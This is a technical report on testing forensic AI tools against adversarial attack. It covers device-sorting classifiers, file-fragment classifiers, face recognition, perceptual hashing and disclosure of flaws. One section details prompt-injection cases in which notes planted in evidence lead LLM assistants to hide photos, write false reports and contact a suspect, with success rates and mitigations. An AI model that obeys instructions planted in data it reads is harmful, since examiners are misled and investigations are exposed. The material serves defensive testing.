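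A laboratory can measure how much harder a detector makes a forger's work by reporting the detection rate at several levels of attacker effort. For example, a detector might catch 92 percent of untouched fakes, 80 percent after resizing, 45 percent after an attack developed on public surrogate models, and 5 percent after an attack by someone with a copy of the product. It would stop careless forgers and hinder skilled ones without access to the product, but anyone who obtained a copy could defeat it. If resizing alone cut detection to 20 percent, the detector would add almost no difficulty.

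## Testing tools that sort the contents of seized devices

A sorting tool processes everything on a seized device, whereas an authenticity detector usually assesses one disputed recording. The sorting tool's labels largely determine which files an examiner opens. The little published research on how easily such tools can be fooled consists of one small study of two commercial products, some work on recovering deleted files, and a few recent experiments with language models.

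### Two commercial products

Sanna and colleagues at the University of Cagliari published the product study in December 2024. They tested Magnet.AI, the module in Magnet Axiom, and Excire Photo AI, the module in X-Ways Forensics. According to X-Ways' *Excire Forensics*, the Excire module gives photos keywords for content such as guns, drugs, nudity, vehicles and text. An examiner can search for photos with certain keywords or filter out photos with others. The examiner can therefore miss a photo of a pistol because it lacks the keyword for guns or has a keyword that they filtered out.

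The team tested the tools on 200 images for the nudity category, 200 images of faces, and three chats. It also looked at how the tools labelled drugs and weapons. The errors included missed sexual images and grapes labelled as drugs, and the tools flagged none of the messages in the three chats.

In the face test, the tools sometimes identified a deepfake of an actor as the real actor. Whether this is an error depends on the purpose of the search. An examiner looking for every picture that appears to show a person would want the deepfake included, but would be wrong to treat it as evidence of where that person had been.

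These results show that the failures occur, but not how often a laboratory should expect them. The study presents its rates in charts without exact figures and does not give the product versions. Three chats are also too few to measure a detection rate. A tool that flags 63 percent of similar chats would miss all three in about 5 percent of such tests.

A more basic limit is that Sanna and colleagues used unusual images and did not search for perturbations that would change a label. Researchers did search for such perturbations in the 2018 test of a commercial image service. Sanna and colleagues therefore measured general robustness, and their results do not give an attack success rate.

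As of October 2026, there appears to be no later published test of either product. The closest work is a thesis project that Molinario describes in *AI Forensics Research*. It has 500 images with weapons, 500 without and 500 that are borderline or unfamiliar. Molinario tests adversarial attacks and ordinary edits, such as blurring, resizing and recompression, on the first two groups. The classifiers are public stand-ins, including ResNet and CLIP, and the project page gives no results.

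A laboratory that owns one of the products could fill much of this gap by running the routine test on the version it owns. For chats, it would first have to collect messages that the tool flags, then change their spelling, reword them in slang or translate them. If the tool flags none of the original messages, as in the Cagliari study, the test cannot measure whether these changes evade detection, and the laboratory should report the poor baseline detection instead.

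### Fragments of deleted files

Deleting a file often removes only the record of where it was stored. The contents stay on the disk, sometimes in scattered pieces, until new data overwrites them. Recovery software can recognise the beginning of many files by a standard sequence of bytes, but a piece from the middle has no such marker. A file-fragment classifier uses the piece's byte patterns to estimate whether it came from a JPEG photo, a video, a spreadsheet or another type of file. *Transformer-Based File Fragment Type Classification for File Carving in Digital Forensics* (Guzhov and Wirth, 2025) treats accurate classification as essential for reconstructing evidence from badly fragmented data.

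If the classifier labels a piece of a deleted pistol photo as part of a music file, the recovery software may never join it to the rest of the photo. An attacker could try to cause this error by altering the file before deleting it. The limits on these changes differ from those on changes to a picture's pixels, because nobody looks at the bytes directly. Changing a few bytes can make a photo unreadable, while adding thousands of meaningless bytes in the right place may have no visible effect. A norm that measures small changes to pixels is therefore a poor measure of which alterations an attacker can make.

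In *Adversarial Shadows in Digital Forensics*, Mary and Sreeja (2026) surveyed attacks on these classifiers. They found no benchmarks designed for the field, no robust evaluation protocols and no systematic research on how the classifiers perform under attack. They also warned that defences borrowed from image or text classification typically work poorly on fragments.

*Attention-based CNN for Adversarial File Fragment Detection Against Padding and Bit-Flip Attacks* (2025), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, takes a first step towards a benchmark. It describes a detector that screens fragments for alterations before classification. The researchers tested it on 30.72 million fragments from 75 file types, using five kinds of alteration. Three kinds added bytes (zeros, random values or data from another file) and two flipped bits (at random or in file headers). The detector caught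 91.3 percent of altered fragments and passed 95.5 percent of unaltered ones.

That false alarm rate would be a problem on a real disk. Suppose software recovers a million fragments, of which the suspect altered 1 percent. At the reported rates, the detector would flag about 9,100 altered fragments and 45,000 unaltered ones. The five alterations are also fairly crude, and an attacker who knew about the detector could look for changes it misses. A tester also has to allow for ordinary errors, since Mary and Sreeja put the accuracy of leading classifiers at only 77 to 79 percent on unaltered fragments.

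### Text that a model treats as an instruction

The makers of sorting tools now also sell language-model assistants. Forensic Focus' *Magnet Forensics Unveils Magnet AI* describes a feature called Intelligent Insights, which answers an investigator's plain-language question with a summary, key findings and links to the source evidence.

An assistant of this kind can make the same mistakes as an image classifier, and it is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data the model reads. A database program can keep its commands separate from the data it stores, but a language model receives the examiner's question and the suspect's files as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in a file as if the examiner had written it. The attacker doesn't need gradients or a surrogate model, only a guess at what text will work.

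Attackers have already tried to mislead automated malware analysis with planted text. *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026) cites a malware sample, which the security company Check Point described in 2025, containing instructions for an AI system to report that it had found no malware. This makes planted text a less speculative threat to criminal evidence than pixel perturbations, though it does not show that suspects plant such text on their phones.

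### Three demonstrations on a disk image

Breitinger and colleagues demonstrated the problem in October 2026 with synthetic evidence. They loaded disk images into Autopsy, a free forensic program, and ran the language model gemma-4-12b on the examiner's computer using the program LM Studio. They connected the model to Autopsy through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to other software. The model could use 18 Autopsy functions, such as listing files and reading their text. All 18 were read-only, so the model could not alter the case.

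Each disk image contained a plain text file with a note meant for the model. The team did not hide these notes. For the second and third demonstrations, the team gave the model extra permissions that an examiner might allow.

| Purpose of the planted note | Permissions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| To suppress two rhinoceros photos by claiming that they showed another animal | Read the case | The model answered that no pictures were classified as rhinos, and cited the note as the reason |
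| To discredit the evidence | Read the case; write files in one folder | The model found the folder and saved a false report that the disk image was unreliable |
| To alert the suspect | Read the case; fetch web pages | The model contacted an address named in the note |

The second note could not specify where to save the report, because a suspect would not know how the examiner's computer was organised. The model found a location by listing the folders it could use. In the third demonstration, the model wrote in its reasoning that the note might be an attack, but contacted the address anyway. A safeguard that relied on the model recognising an attack would therefore have failed. In a real case, contacting the address could alert the suspect that police were examining the device.

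Each demonstration was a single run on a small model, and the team had worked on the wording of the notes beforehand. One success proves that the attack is possible, but its success rate under the same conditions could be anywhere from a few percent to 100 percent.

Breitinger and colleagues also ran wider tests, but give no success rates for them. All three attacks also worked on gemma-4-26b. The first worked on ministral-3-8B, and the other two on qwen3.8-27b and gpt-oss-20b. Larger models were harder to fool. Attacks often failed because the model never opened the note, on both small disk images and full Windows ones. Some models read the note but treated it as untrusted. The team suggests that the most vulnerable models are skilled enough to search the evidence and find the note, but not skilled enough to recognize the deception.

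By default, LM Studio requires the examiner to approve each action. The examiner can also allow every action with a single click, and may well do so after approving dozens of harmless requests. Refusing permission to write files or use the network would have stopped the second and third attacks but not the first, which needed only permission to read the evidence.

### What the tools, the examiner and the model see

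The first attack worked partly because the link to Autopsy delivered every file as text, even though gemma-4-12b can interpret images. The model therefore could not check the note about the photos, whereas an examiner could have checked it by opening either one.

Breitinger and colleagues call such differences a perception gap. The table gives some of their examples for a simple set-up in which the tools extract text and metadata but cannot read words inside pictures, the examiner opens documents normally, and the model receives only text.

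| Planted content | Do the tools see it? | Does the examiner see it? | Does the model see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text in a document | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White text on a white PDF page | Yes | No | Yes |
| Text in a photo's metadata | Yes | Not in routine review | Yes, if the software passes the metadata on as text |
| Text drawn as a picture | No | Yes | No |

White text on a white page suits an attacker best, because the model can read it but the examiner can't see it. Checking the model's answer against the source file might not reveal the manipulation, since the examiner could open the right PDF, read every visible word and find nothing wrong. The hidden text would appear in the plain text that Autopsy extracts, but the examiner would have to think to look there.

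The volume of data causes a similar problem. If a planted note makes the model omit a chat, an examiner who checks only the files in the model's answer has no reason to open that chat. In the rhinoceros demonstration, the model's answer mentioned the note, so a careful examiner could have investigated it. The team did not test hidden notes.

Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. For example, a program could convert each PDF page to an image, read the visible words, and compare them with the extracted text. The examiner could then check any page where the two differ greatly. If the model cannot receive photos at all, someone has to change the software that connects it to the evidence.

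A false statement can mislead a model without containing an instruction. Suppose the handgun seller changes the location stored in a photo so that it no longer matches the street in the picture. The examiner is unlikely to compare the two, and a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would miss the change. A model given both the photo and the location could detect the conflict, but it might also rely on the false location. False statements do not always work. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which comments claiming that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models reviewing it.

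### How often the attack works

Two other studies repeated their attacks often enough to measure success rates. Kim, Kim and Min (2026), a different team from the one in the deepfake contest, used GPT-4o to classify synthetic messages as normal or suspicious. They planted instructions in 300 messages to make 9,000 altered versions. GPT-4o classified the original messages almost perfectly, but gave 31.3 percent of the altered versions the label the attacker wanted.

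Planted instructions to call a normal message suspicious succeeded against GPT-4o 54.1 percent of the time, while those to call a suspicious message normal succeeded only 8.5 percent of the time. An attacker could therefore flood the examiner with false alarms much more easily than hide a particular conversation. A person who opens a falsely flagged message may also see the planted text. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the rates may differ for current models.

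Nakajima, a security specialist at the Japanese company NTT DATA, tested AI agents that investigate hacked computers. The agents used Velociraptor, a program that collects evidence from running machines, and had to say whether any scheduled tasks on a Windows computer looked suspicious. One task contained planted text that imitated the end of a data record, so that the model might treat what followed as a new instruction. Nakajima tried four models with four ways of asking the question and ran each combination 50 times. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack hid the malicious task.

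| Way of asking | gpt-oss-120B | qwen3-235B | gemini-2.5-flash-lite | gemini-2.5-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed request with a fixed answer format | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual request | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

The number in each of the first two names is the model's size in billions of parameters. Both models are several times larger than any that Breitinger and colleagues tried, yet the attack nearly always succeeded with some requests. The attacks and tasks were different, so these results do not contradict the smaller experiments, but they show that a laboratory cannot rely on a model's size for protection.

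The attack's success depended on how the examiner worded the request. With qwen3-235B, the attack never succeeded against the detailed request and succeeded every time against two of the shorter ones. Nakajima credits the detailed request's fixed answer format, which left the model little room to change its task. That request also listed signs of suspicious activity to look for, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the format from that of the extra guidance. With 0 successes in 50 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

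### Mitigations

Breitinger and colleagues proposed six mitigations but tested only one. They added a function that let the model view image files, then repeated the rhinoceros attack on two models. The attack failed on gemma-4-12b, whose output noted that the note contradicted the photos. The change did not stop the attack on the other model. It would also help little against a false note about a chat or a bank transfer, because the model could not check such a claim against a picture.

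The table combines their proposals with results from the other two studies.

| Mitigation | What it is meant to prevent | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model see image files | False claims about pictures | Worked for one of two models |
| Tell the model that evidence is untrusted data | Instructions in the evidence | Reduced success from 31.3% to 0.6% with GPT-4o |
| Require answers in a fixed format | Changes to the model's task | Success of 0 to 12% across four models, with a more detailed request |
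| Let the model write only in a case folder, with size or rate limits | Damage to other files | Proposed, not tested |
| Restrict the model's other permissions and run it in isolation | Commands on the examiner's systems | Nakajima reports that a restricted role blocks the commands, but not attacks that hide or misrepresent evidence |
| Block network access | Messages to the suspect | Not tested, but blocks the route that the third attack used |
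| Plant a known test instruction before processing evidence | Use of a vulnerable set-up | Proposed, not tested |

The message-sorting result comes from only one model and one set of attacks, although it looks impressive, particularly as the warning did not make GPT-4o less accurate on unaltered messages. Breitinger and colleagues found that the effect of such warnings varied. They think it is safer for the software to mark everything from the evidence as untrusted than to rely on one sentence at the start. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Hines and colleagues used marking to reduce attack success from more than 50 percent to less than 2 percent. However, an attacker who knows the marks can imitate them, as Nakajima's planted text imitated the end of a data record. A laboratory should therefore include in its test an adaptive attack written by someone who knows how the product marks evidence.

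Restricting the tool's permissions and blocking its network access are worthwhile even without further experiments, because they help protect the examiner's computer and the secrecy of the investigation if the model follows a malicious instruction. Neither prevents a false conclusion in the report, so an examiner still has to check important answers against evidence the model did not select.

### Testing an assistant

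A laboratory can test its own assistant by planting a harmless note in a copy of staged evidence. It should ask the same question many times with and without the note, because a language model can give different answers to identical questions. The runs without the note are needed because models sometimes invent files or miss real ones even when nobody is attacking them. The tester should also save the log of every file the model opened and every function it used. In some of Breitinger and colleagues' runs, the model sent Autopsy the wrong search settings, and the link between the two programs returned all the data without reporting an error.

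Suppose a laboratory asks its assistant to find handgun photos, and the assistant lists them correctly in all 50 runs without a planted note. With the note, it omits them in 10 of 50 runs, so the attack succeeds 20 percent of the time. According to the log, the assistant opened the note in only 20 runs, including those 10, so the attack succeeded in half the runs where the assistant read the note. A suspect could make the note easier to find by putting copies in many folders. The laboratory should report both rates, because an update that makes the assistant open fewer files could lower the overall rate without making the assistant any less likely to omit the photos after reading the note.

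## Testing face recognition and known-file matching

Face recognition and known-file matching compare a picture with a particular reference, such as a custody photo or an entry in a database of known abuse images, whereas a sorting tool assigns a picture to a category. Both matching methods convert each picture into a code and report a match when the distance between two codes falls below a threshold. An attacker can move a code away from its true reference to hide a match, or towards another reference to create a false one.

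### Codes, distances and thresholds

A face recognition network computes a list of numbers, called an embedding, from a face. During training, the network learns to give photos of the same person nearby embeddings and photos of different people distant ones. Real embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the handgun seller's custody photo has the embedding (0.80, 0.60, 0.00), and the program compares three other photos with it.

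| Photo | Embedding | Distance | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller, in a clear selfie | (0.60, 0.80, 0.00) | 0.28 | match | match | match |
| Another man who looks like him | (0.96, 0.28, 0.00) | 0.36 | no match | false match | false match |
| The seller, in a dim room | (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) | 0.68 | missed | missed | match |

The table uses the Euclidean distance, which for the selfie is √(0.20² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.28. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 matches the seller in the dim room but also matches the other man. No threshold avoids both errors, because the other man's embedding is closer to that of the custody photo than the seller's embedding in poor light is.

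For known files, the code is a perceptual hash, which, unlike a cryptographic hash, changes only slightly when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. *MONET* (2026) describes a common algorithm, pHash, which converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels, and measures the strength of 64 broad patterns of light and dark. Each of the hash's 64 bits records whether one pattern is stronger than the median. The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of bits that differ, so 10110010 and 10110110 are at distance 1. Facebook's PDQ works similarly but produces 256 bits. Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network to compute an embedding of 128 numbers, then reduces it to 96 bits.

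Hash matching misses copies even when nobody is attacking it. *Dataset Collections* (2026) reports a search for duplicate medical images in which 5,000 pairs were checked by hand. At the chosen threshold, 99 percent of the flagged pairs were true duplicates, but so were about a quarter of the unflagged pairs. Each pair was an image and its closest candidate, so duplicates would be much rarer among random pairs.

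False matches become more common as the reference database grows. If unrelated faces match once in a million comparisons, searching a database of 10,000 people produces a false match about 1 percent of the time, while searching one of 12 million people produces 12 false matches on average.

### Printed glasses in 2016

An attack on face recognition can aim for evasion (also called dodging), where a person tries not to be recognised, or impersonation, where they try to be recognised as a specific other person. Evasion is usually easier because any embedding far enough from the person's own will do. A suspect can alter the pixels of photos stored on a phone, but can usually mislead a street camera only by changing their appearance.

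In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues compared digital and physical attacks on face-recognition networks they could inspect. When they could alter any pixel on the face, every attempt at evasion and impersonation succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 intensity steps per pixel. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, so such subtle changes would be very unlikely to work in front of a camera.

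The team therefore confined the changes to eyeglass frames and designed them to tolerate small movements and printing errors. Printing a pair cost about $0.22. Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, standing a fixed distance from the camera. Each tried to fool two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143.

All three evaded both networks, in 80 to 100 percent of their photos, though one of them at first failed completely against the smaller network and succeeded only with larger frames. Impersonation was less consistent, with four of the six attempts working in 88 to 100 percent of photos and the other two in about 16 percent. The researchers then accepted a match only if the network's probability exceeded a threshold high enough to reject nearly all ordinary strangers. The two weak attempts failed every time, while the other four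 succeeded in 48, 75, 100 and 100 percent of photos. A stricter threshold therefore helps against impersonation but not against evasion, because an evader wants the system to reject the match.

Sharif and colleagues also altered pictures of glasses to attack Face++, a commercial service that they had trained to recognise ten people. They succeeded in impersonation for all four pairs of people they tried, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. They did not print these glasses. *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) reports improved glasses for both goals.

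These experiments showed that physical attacks were possible, but their success rates do not apply to current police systems. The networks classified faces from a set of at most 143 people in the physical tests, and the team did not test outdoor lighting or varying distances.

### Results on newer systems

In recent work, evasion is still easier than impersonation. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) tested patches against models that look for the same person in pictures from different cameras. It measured mean average precision, which is high when the correct pictures rank near the top of the search results. The patches reduced this from 90 to 0.4 percent in white-box tests and from 72 to 0.4 percent in black-box tests. Impersonation succeeded only 27 percent of the time on a collection of celebrity photos. The tests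 used public datasets, so a laboratory cannot assume these figures apply to its own product.

Evidence on physical attacks is mixed. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) reports that researchers have struggled to make adversarial make-up work in real-world conditions, but it also describes an attack using a 3D-printed object worn on the face that can evade both recognition systems and the checks meant to detect disguises.

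A master face is a synthetic face designed to match many different people. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) reports that several follow-up studies found the original master faces effective only against outdated systems. Against recent systems under realistic conditions, their success rate was no higher than the ordinary false match rate. A tester should therefore also measure how often strangers' unaltered faces match the same targets. If 1 percent of strangers match and 1 percent of attack faces match, the attack has not increased the chance of a match.

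The choice of surrogate also affects the result. *FACESEC*, a framework published in 2021, tested five face recognition systems and found that knowing a system's architecture helped a black-box attacker much more than knowing its training data. A laboratory testing a closed product should therefore try surrogates with different architectures before collecting more training photos.

### What NIST's face evaluations cover

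NIST runs the best-known independent tests of face recognition. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* divides them into two programmes. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) measures how well algorithms verify or identify people, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers other analysis of face images. FRTE is still running. In August, the face recognition company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced its results in the FRTE identification test, which searches a gallery of 12 million people.

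FRTE results help a laboratory choose an algorithm and judge its ordinary errors. In 2019, NIST published tests of nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images and found that most were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A laboratory should report its own error rates by group, because an overall rate can hide a high rate of false matches in one group.

In a 2023 FATE study, NIST tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers with nine types of presentation attack, in which a person tries to deceive the system by showing the camera something such as a mask or a photo. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) explains that the algorithms worked passively on ordinary two-dimensional images. Passive methods suit evidence because nobody can ask a person in an old recording to turn their head. NIST tested all 82 algorithms on impersonation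 but only 27 on evasion, according to ID Tech Wire's *Aware Outperforms in NIST's FATE Presentation Attack Program*. NIST kept some attack types secret so that developers could not tune their software to them.

None of these evaluations appears to measure how well a face search withstands perturbations computed against it. They also test algorithms that developers submit, not a laboratory's complete product with its own gallery, threshold and examiners. A high FRTE ranking is therefore not evidence that a product resists adversarial examples.

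### How a candidate list changes the risk

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) distinguishes identification from investigation. In identification, the system reports only matches that pass a threshold. In investigation, it applies no threshold and returns a fixed number of the most similar people for an examiner to compare.

Evasion is harder when examiners see a list of candidates instead of only the first result. Suppose a laboratory searches for 200 people who are all in its gallery. With unaltered photos, the right person appears first in 190 searches and among the top 20 in 196. After an attack, the right person appears first in 60 and among the top 20 in 120. The attack success rate is 68 percent if examiners see only the first result, but 39 percent if they see all 20. Examiners cannot identify the 80 people missing from the lists, and if they recognise the right person in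 90 percent of the other 120 lists, they identify 108 of the 200 people.

The list also creates a risk, because the system returns candidates even when the person is not in the gallery. Searches for 200 such people would produce 4,000 candidates, all of them wrong. If examiners accepted 1 in 1,000, they would wrongly identify four people. Larger galleries increase this risk, because they are more likely to contain a stranger who closely resembles the person in the photo.

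A perturbed photo is probably less likely to fool an examiner than a natural lookalike is. If the system matches a perturbed photo of the seller to another man, the photo still looks like the seller to a person. This helps only if the examiner compares the photos independently, so the laboratory should hide the system's scores and ranking during the review. The tester should also report the system's errors separately from the examiners', because otherwise a weak algorithm may go unnoticed when the examiners are good.

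### Hiding a known file

Most published attacks on perceptual hashes concern client-side scanning, in which software on a person's phone or computer checks pictures against a database. Apple announced such a system in 2021, using NeuralHash, and later abandoned it. A forensic laboratory runs the comparison itself after a device is seized, but it may use the same kinds of hash.

*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) tested pHash, PDQ and three other hashing algorithms. The attacker could compute the hash of any picture and knew the threshold, but did not need to know how the algorithm worked. The tests used 10,000 ordinary pictures from ImageNet and three thresholds for each algorithm. Every attack succeeded except on one picture with one algorithm. The altered pictures kept their visible content, although PDQ seemed to require the most noticeable changes.

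Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, got similar results with NeuralHash. They extracted its network from a Mac and changed the hash of all 10,000 test pictures. They counted a change of one bit as a success, which matters only if a system requires identical hashes. But the attack also succeeded on every picture when they required half of the bits to change. They also measured how edits available in ordinary image software affected the hashes of nearly 1.3 million pictures. Moderate compression changed only about 2 percent of the bits, while some other edits changed more than a third.

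Keeping the algorithm on a server does not remove the risk. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) cites successful attacks by people who could submit only a limited number of queries to a server. It adds that a change that defeats one perceptual hash often defeats others. A laboratory therefore cannot assume that a second hash will find what the first missed. When a search finds no known files, the report should state only that the tool found no match. The unmatched pictures still have to go through the content classifiers.

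### What a looser threshold costs

Raising the threshold forces an attacker to change a picture more, but it also causes more harmless pictures to match. Jain and colleagues measured this with a database of 100,000 pictures and 500,000 others that were not in it. They estimated how many harmless pictures each threshold would flag among the 4.5 billion that people shared on WhatsApp each day in 2017. The last column of the table applies the same rates to the handgun seller's 40,000 photos, assuming that none is in the database.

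| Hash | Bits allowed to differ | Harmless pictures flagged on WhatsApp per day | False matches among 40,000 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ (256 bits) | 70 | about 1 million | about 9 |
| PDQ | 85 | about 130 million | about 1,200 |
| PDQ | 90 | about 1.6 billion | about 14,000 |
| pHash (64 bits) | 6 | about 2 million | about 18 |
| pHash | 10 | about 104 million | about 900 |
| pHash | 14 | about 3.3 billion | about 29,000 |

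An examiner could review 9 or 18 false matches in minutes. At the loosest settings, the tool would no longer be useful for triage and would still miss some attacked pictures. With 500,000 references, 23.4 percent of the attacked pictures evaded PDQ at its loosest setting and 3.4 percent evaded pHash. pHash caught most of them mainly because it matched most pictures to some reference.

Harmless pictures match references far more often than they would if pHash codes were random. With random codes, a harmless picture would come within 6 bits of one of 100,000 references about once in 2 million pictures, but the estimate in the table is about once in 2,000. Shared layouts may explain the difference. *MONET* reports unrelated pictures only one bit apart because they shared a simple layout, such as horizontal stripes or a small object on a plain background.

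Later studies confirm that threshold choice has limits. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ₁-Distance Predicates* (2025) found that the loosest threshold with no false matches in its dataset was still too strict to stop some attacks. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) allowed one false match per 100 million comparisons and found no usable threshold for pHash, because different pictures had identical codes more often than that. That limit is not especially strict for a large database. Jain and colleagues note that the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once reported 47.2 million entries. At one false match per 100 million comparisons, searching that many entries would produce about one false match for every two harmless pictures.

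Jain and colleagues considered other defences. Adding altered copies to the database would probably not help much, because repeated attacks on the same picture produced widely scattered hashes. Waiting until a person has several matches before acting would probably not help much either. In their model, someone with 100 altered illegal pictures among 1,000 was about as likely to reach a given number of matches as someone with none. Longer hashes may help by separating different pictures better, but they also reveal more about a picture's content.

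A hash can also be trained to resist attacks. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes a 96-bit hash trained on adversarial examples and reports that neural-network hashes are generally more robust than classifiers. This is consistent with the attacks on NeuralHash, since a hash can be more robust than a classifier and still be easy to defeat. A laboratory should ask for the results of an adaptive attack before relying on such a hash.

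### Forced collisions

A forced collision is a harmless picture that someone has altered to match the hash of a different picture. It causes a false match, whereas evasion causes a missed item, so a tool needs a separate test for it. Struppek and colleagues tried to alter 10,000 pictures so that each exactly matched a hash in a stand-in database of 20,580 dog photos. They succeeded with 90.8 percent. Many of the changes were hard to notice, though some left visible patches of colour.

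Struppek and colleagues warn that someone could send pictures altered to match a listed hash to innocent people to get them flagged, or circulate so many that reviewers could not keep up. An attacker needs a hash from the real database, but the team does not think keeping the database secret fully protects against the attack. Loosening the matching threshold to resist evasion would make collisions easier, because an altered picture's hash would only have to be close to a listed one.

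An examiner who opens the picture can see that the match is false, so the danger is greatest when a laboratory counts matches automatically to spare its staff from viewing abuse images. The laboratory can still avoid most of that viewing by comparing cryptographic hashes first. If the SHA-256 hashes match, the file is an exact copy of the listed one, because there is no practical way to make a different picture with the same hash. If only the perceptual hashes match, an authorised examiner should view the picture before anyone reports it as known material or uses it to justify an arrest.

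A second perceptual hash can help decide which matches to review first, because a picture designed to collide under one algorithm will probably not collide under an unrelated one. It should not be used to discard matches automatically, since a genuine copy may match under only one algorithm.

### Testing a matcher with harmless pictures

The dog photos also show how a laboratory can test hash matching without abuse material. The matching step works the same way whatever the pictures show, so the tester can build a database of openly licensed pictures. The tester can then count how many copies the software misses after ordinary compression, resizing and sending through messaging apps, and how many unrelated pictures it wrongly matches. The developer or an authorised body can use the same pictures to test deliberate evasion and collisions. Whoever runs those tests should give laboratories the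 success rates and recommended safeguards, but not the altered files or the method.

The unrelated pictures must not include copies of the references, or the tester will count correct matches as errors. Jain and colleagues revised their published results after reviewers pointed out that ImageNet contains duplicates.

A small test database also makes a tool look better than it is. Suppose a laboratory uses 10,000 references and the tool wrongly matches 12 of 50,000 unrelated pictures, or 0.024 percent. That rate grows roughly in proportion to the number of references. When Jain and colleagues increased the database from 100,000 to 500,000 pictures, the rate for PDQ at its strictest setting rose from about 0.02 to 0.11 percent. With a million references, the laboratory should therefore expect a rate of about 2.4 percent, or roughly 960 false matches on the seller's phone.

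A laboratory should not treat a hash list as anonymous when it shares test records. Struppek and colleagues trained a network to guess what a picture showed from its NeuralHash code alone. It chose the right class from 1,000 options 4.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing. One guess is unreliable, but thousands of hashes from the same phone could reveal the general kinds of pictures on it.

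## Reporting a flaw to the developer and to users

A laboratory that confirms a flaw in an evidence classifier usually cannot fix the product itself, and other laboratories may rely on the same release. The usual response is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to the developer, then publishes it after an agreed time or a fix. Security specialists call the waiting period an embargo.

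Two international standards describe how a developer should handle a reported flaw. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing information about flaws and fixes. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the steps in between, investigating the report and preparing a fix. A tester can use the standards to judge whether a developer is handling a report properly.

The CVE Program, which gives publicly disclosed software flaws a common identifier, once advised the organisations that assign its identifiers to follow both standards where possible. Its current rules, the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), require no particular disclosure policy. They list what such policies commonly contain, including attempts to notify the supplier, an embargo, an agreed publication date and a public advisory.

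### From a failed test to a public advisory

In the earlier invented test, the laboratory's program flagged 190 of 200 staged handgun photos, but only 38 after the laboratory perturbed them using surrogate models. A second person should reproduce this result on a fresh installation of the current release before the laboratory reports it.

Reproducing a misclassification rate takes more care than reproducing a crash. The program missed ten photos before anyone altered them, so one missed photo doesn't prove the attack works. If the program gives repeatable scores, the developer should get the same result from the same 200 altered files. The developer can then run the attack on 50 new photos that the program normally recognises. If the true success rate is 80 percent, the attack should make the program miss between 34 and 45 of them about 95 percent of the time. If the program misses far fewer,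 the flaw may depend on the laboratory's own photos.

The laboratory then assesses the harm. A failure on dark photos, for example, is more urgent than a perturbation that can only be made with a copy of the product, because it affects even unaltered photos. The laboratory should work out what examiners can do immediately, such as lowering the threshold or checking more of the unflagged files.

The report to the developer should include the product version, settings, counts, altered files, attack code and a proposed publication date. The laboratory should send it through an encrypted channel.

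If the developer does not reply or disputes the result, or if several companies sell the same model, the laboratory can ask a coordinator to help. In the United States, the main ones are CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Both are likely to be busy. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026) quotes a CISA official who put her team's load at 360 to 400 cases at a time. Participants at a July forum of the CVE Program (2026) said that rising numbers of reports add work at every stage, from checking a flaw to repairing it. A report that a coordinator can verify quickly, with little setup, will probably move faster.

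The two sides then agree a disclosure date. Embargoes typically last 45 days, according to *The DNAForge Vulnerability* (Adams, Gaydosh Combs and colleagues, 2026), a presentation about the DNA case described below. A classifier may need longer, because the developer has to retrain and retest the model, and laboratories then have to validate the new release before they use it in casework. One solution is to set an early date for a warning with interim measures and a later date for the details.

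Finally, the developer or the finder publishes an advisory. It should list the affected versions, describe the kind of attack and the measured loss, and include steps for examiners to follow until they can install a fix. If the fix only makes the attack harder, the advisory should give the attack's success rate before and after the fix.

### Why adversarial examples fit this process badly

Coordinated disclosure developed around ordinary software flaws. If a program crashes on a malformed photo because one line of code reads too far into memory, the developer corrects that line, and anyone can check that the photo no longer crashes it. A classifier's mistake comes from the combined effect of perhaps millions of weights, so no single line can be corrected. The developer can retrain the model until it recognises the reported photos, but new adversarial photos may still fool it.

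The developer and the laboratory may disagree about when the flaw is fixed. Suppose retraining cuts the attack success rate from 80 to 30 percent. The developer may consider that a fix, while the laboratory still misses almost a third of the handgun photos altered by the attack. They can avoid some of this disagreement by agreeing at the start on a measure, such as recall under a new adaptive attack at a fixed false-positive rate.

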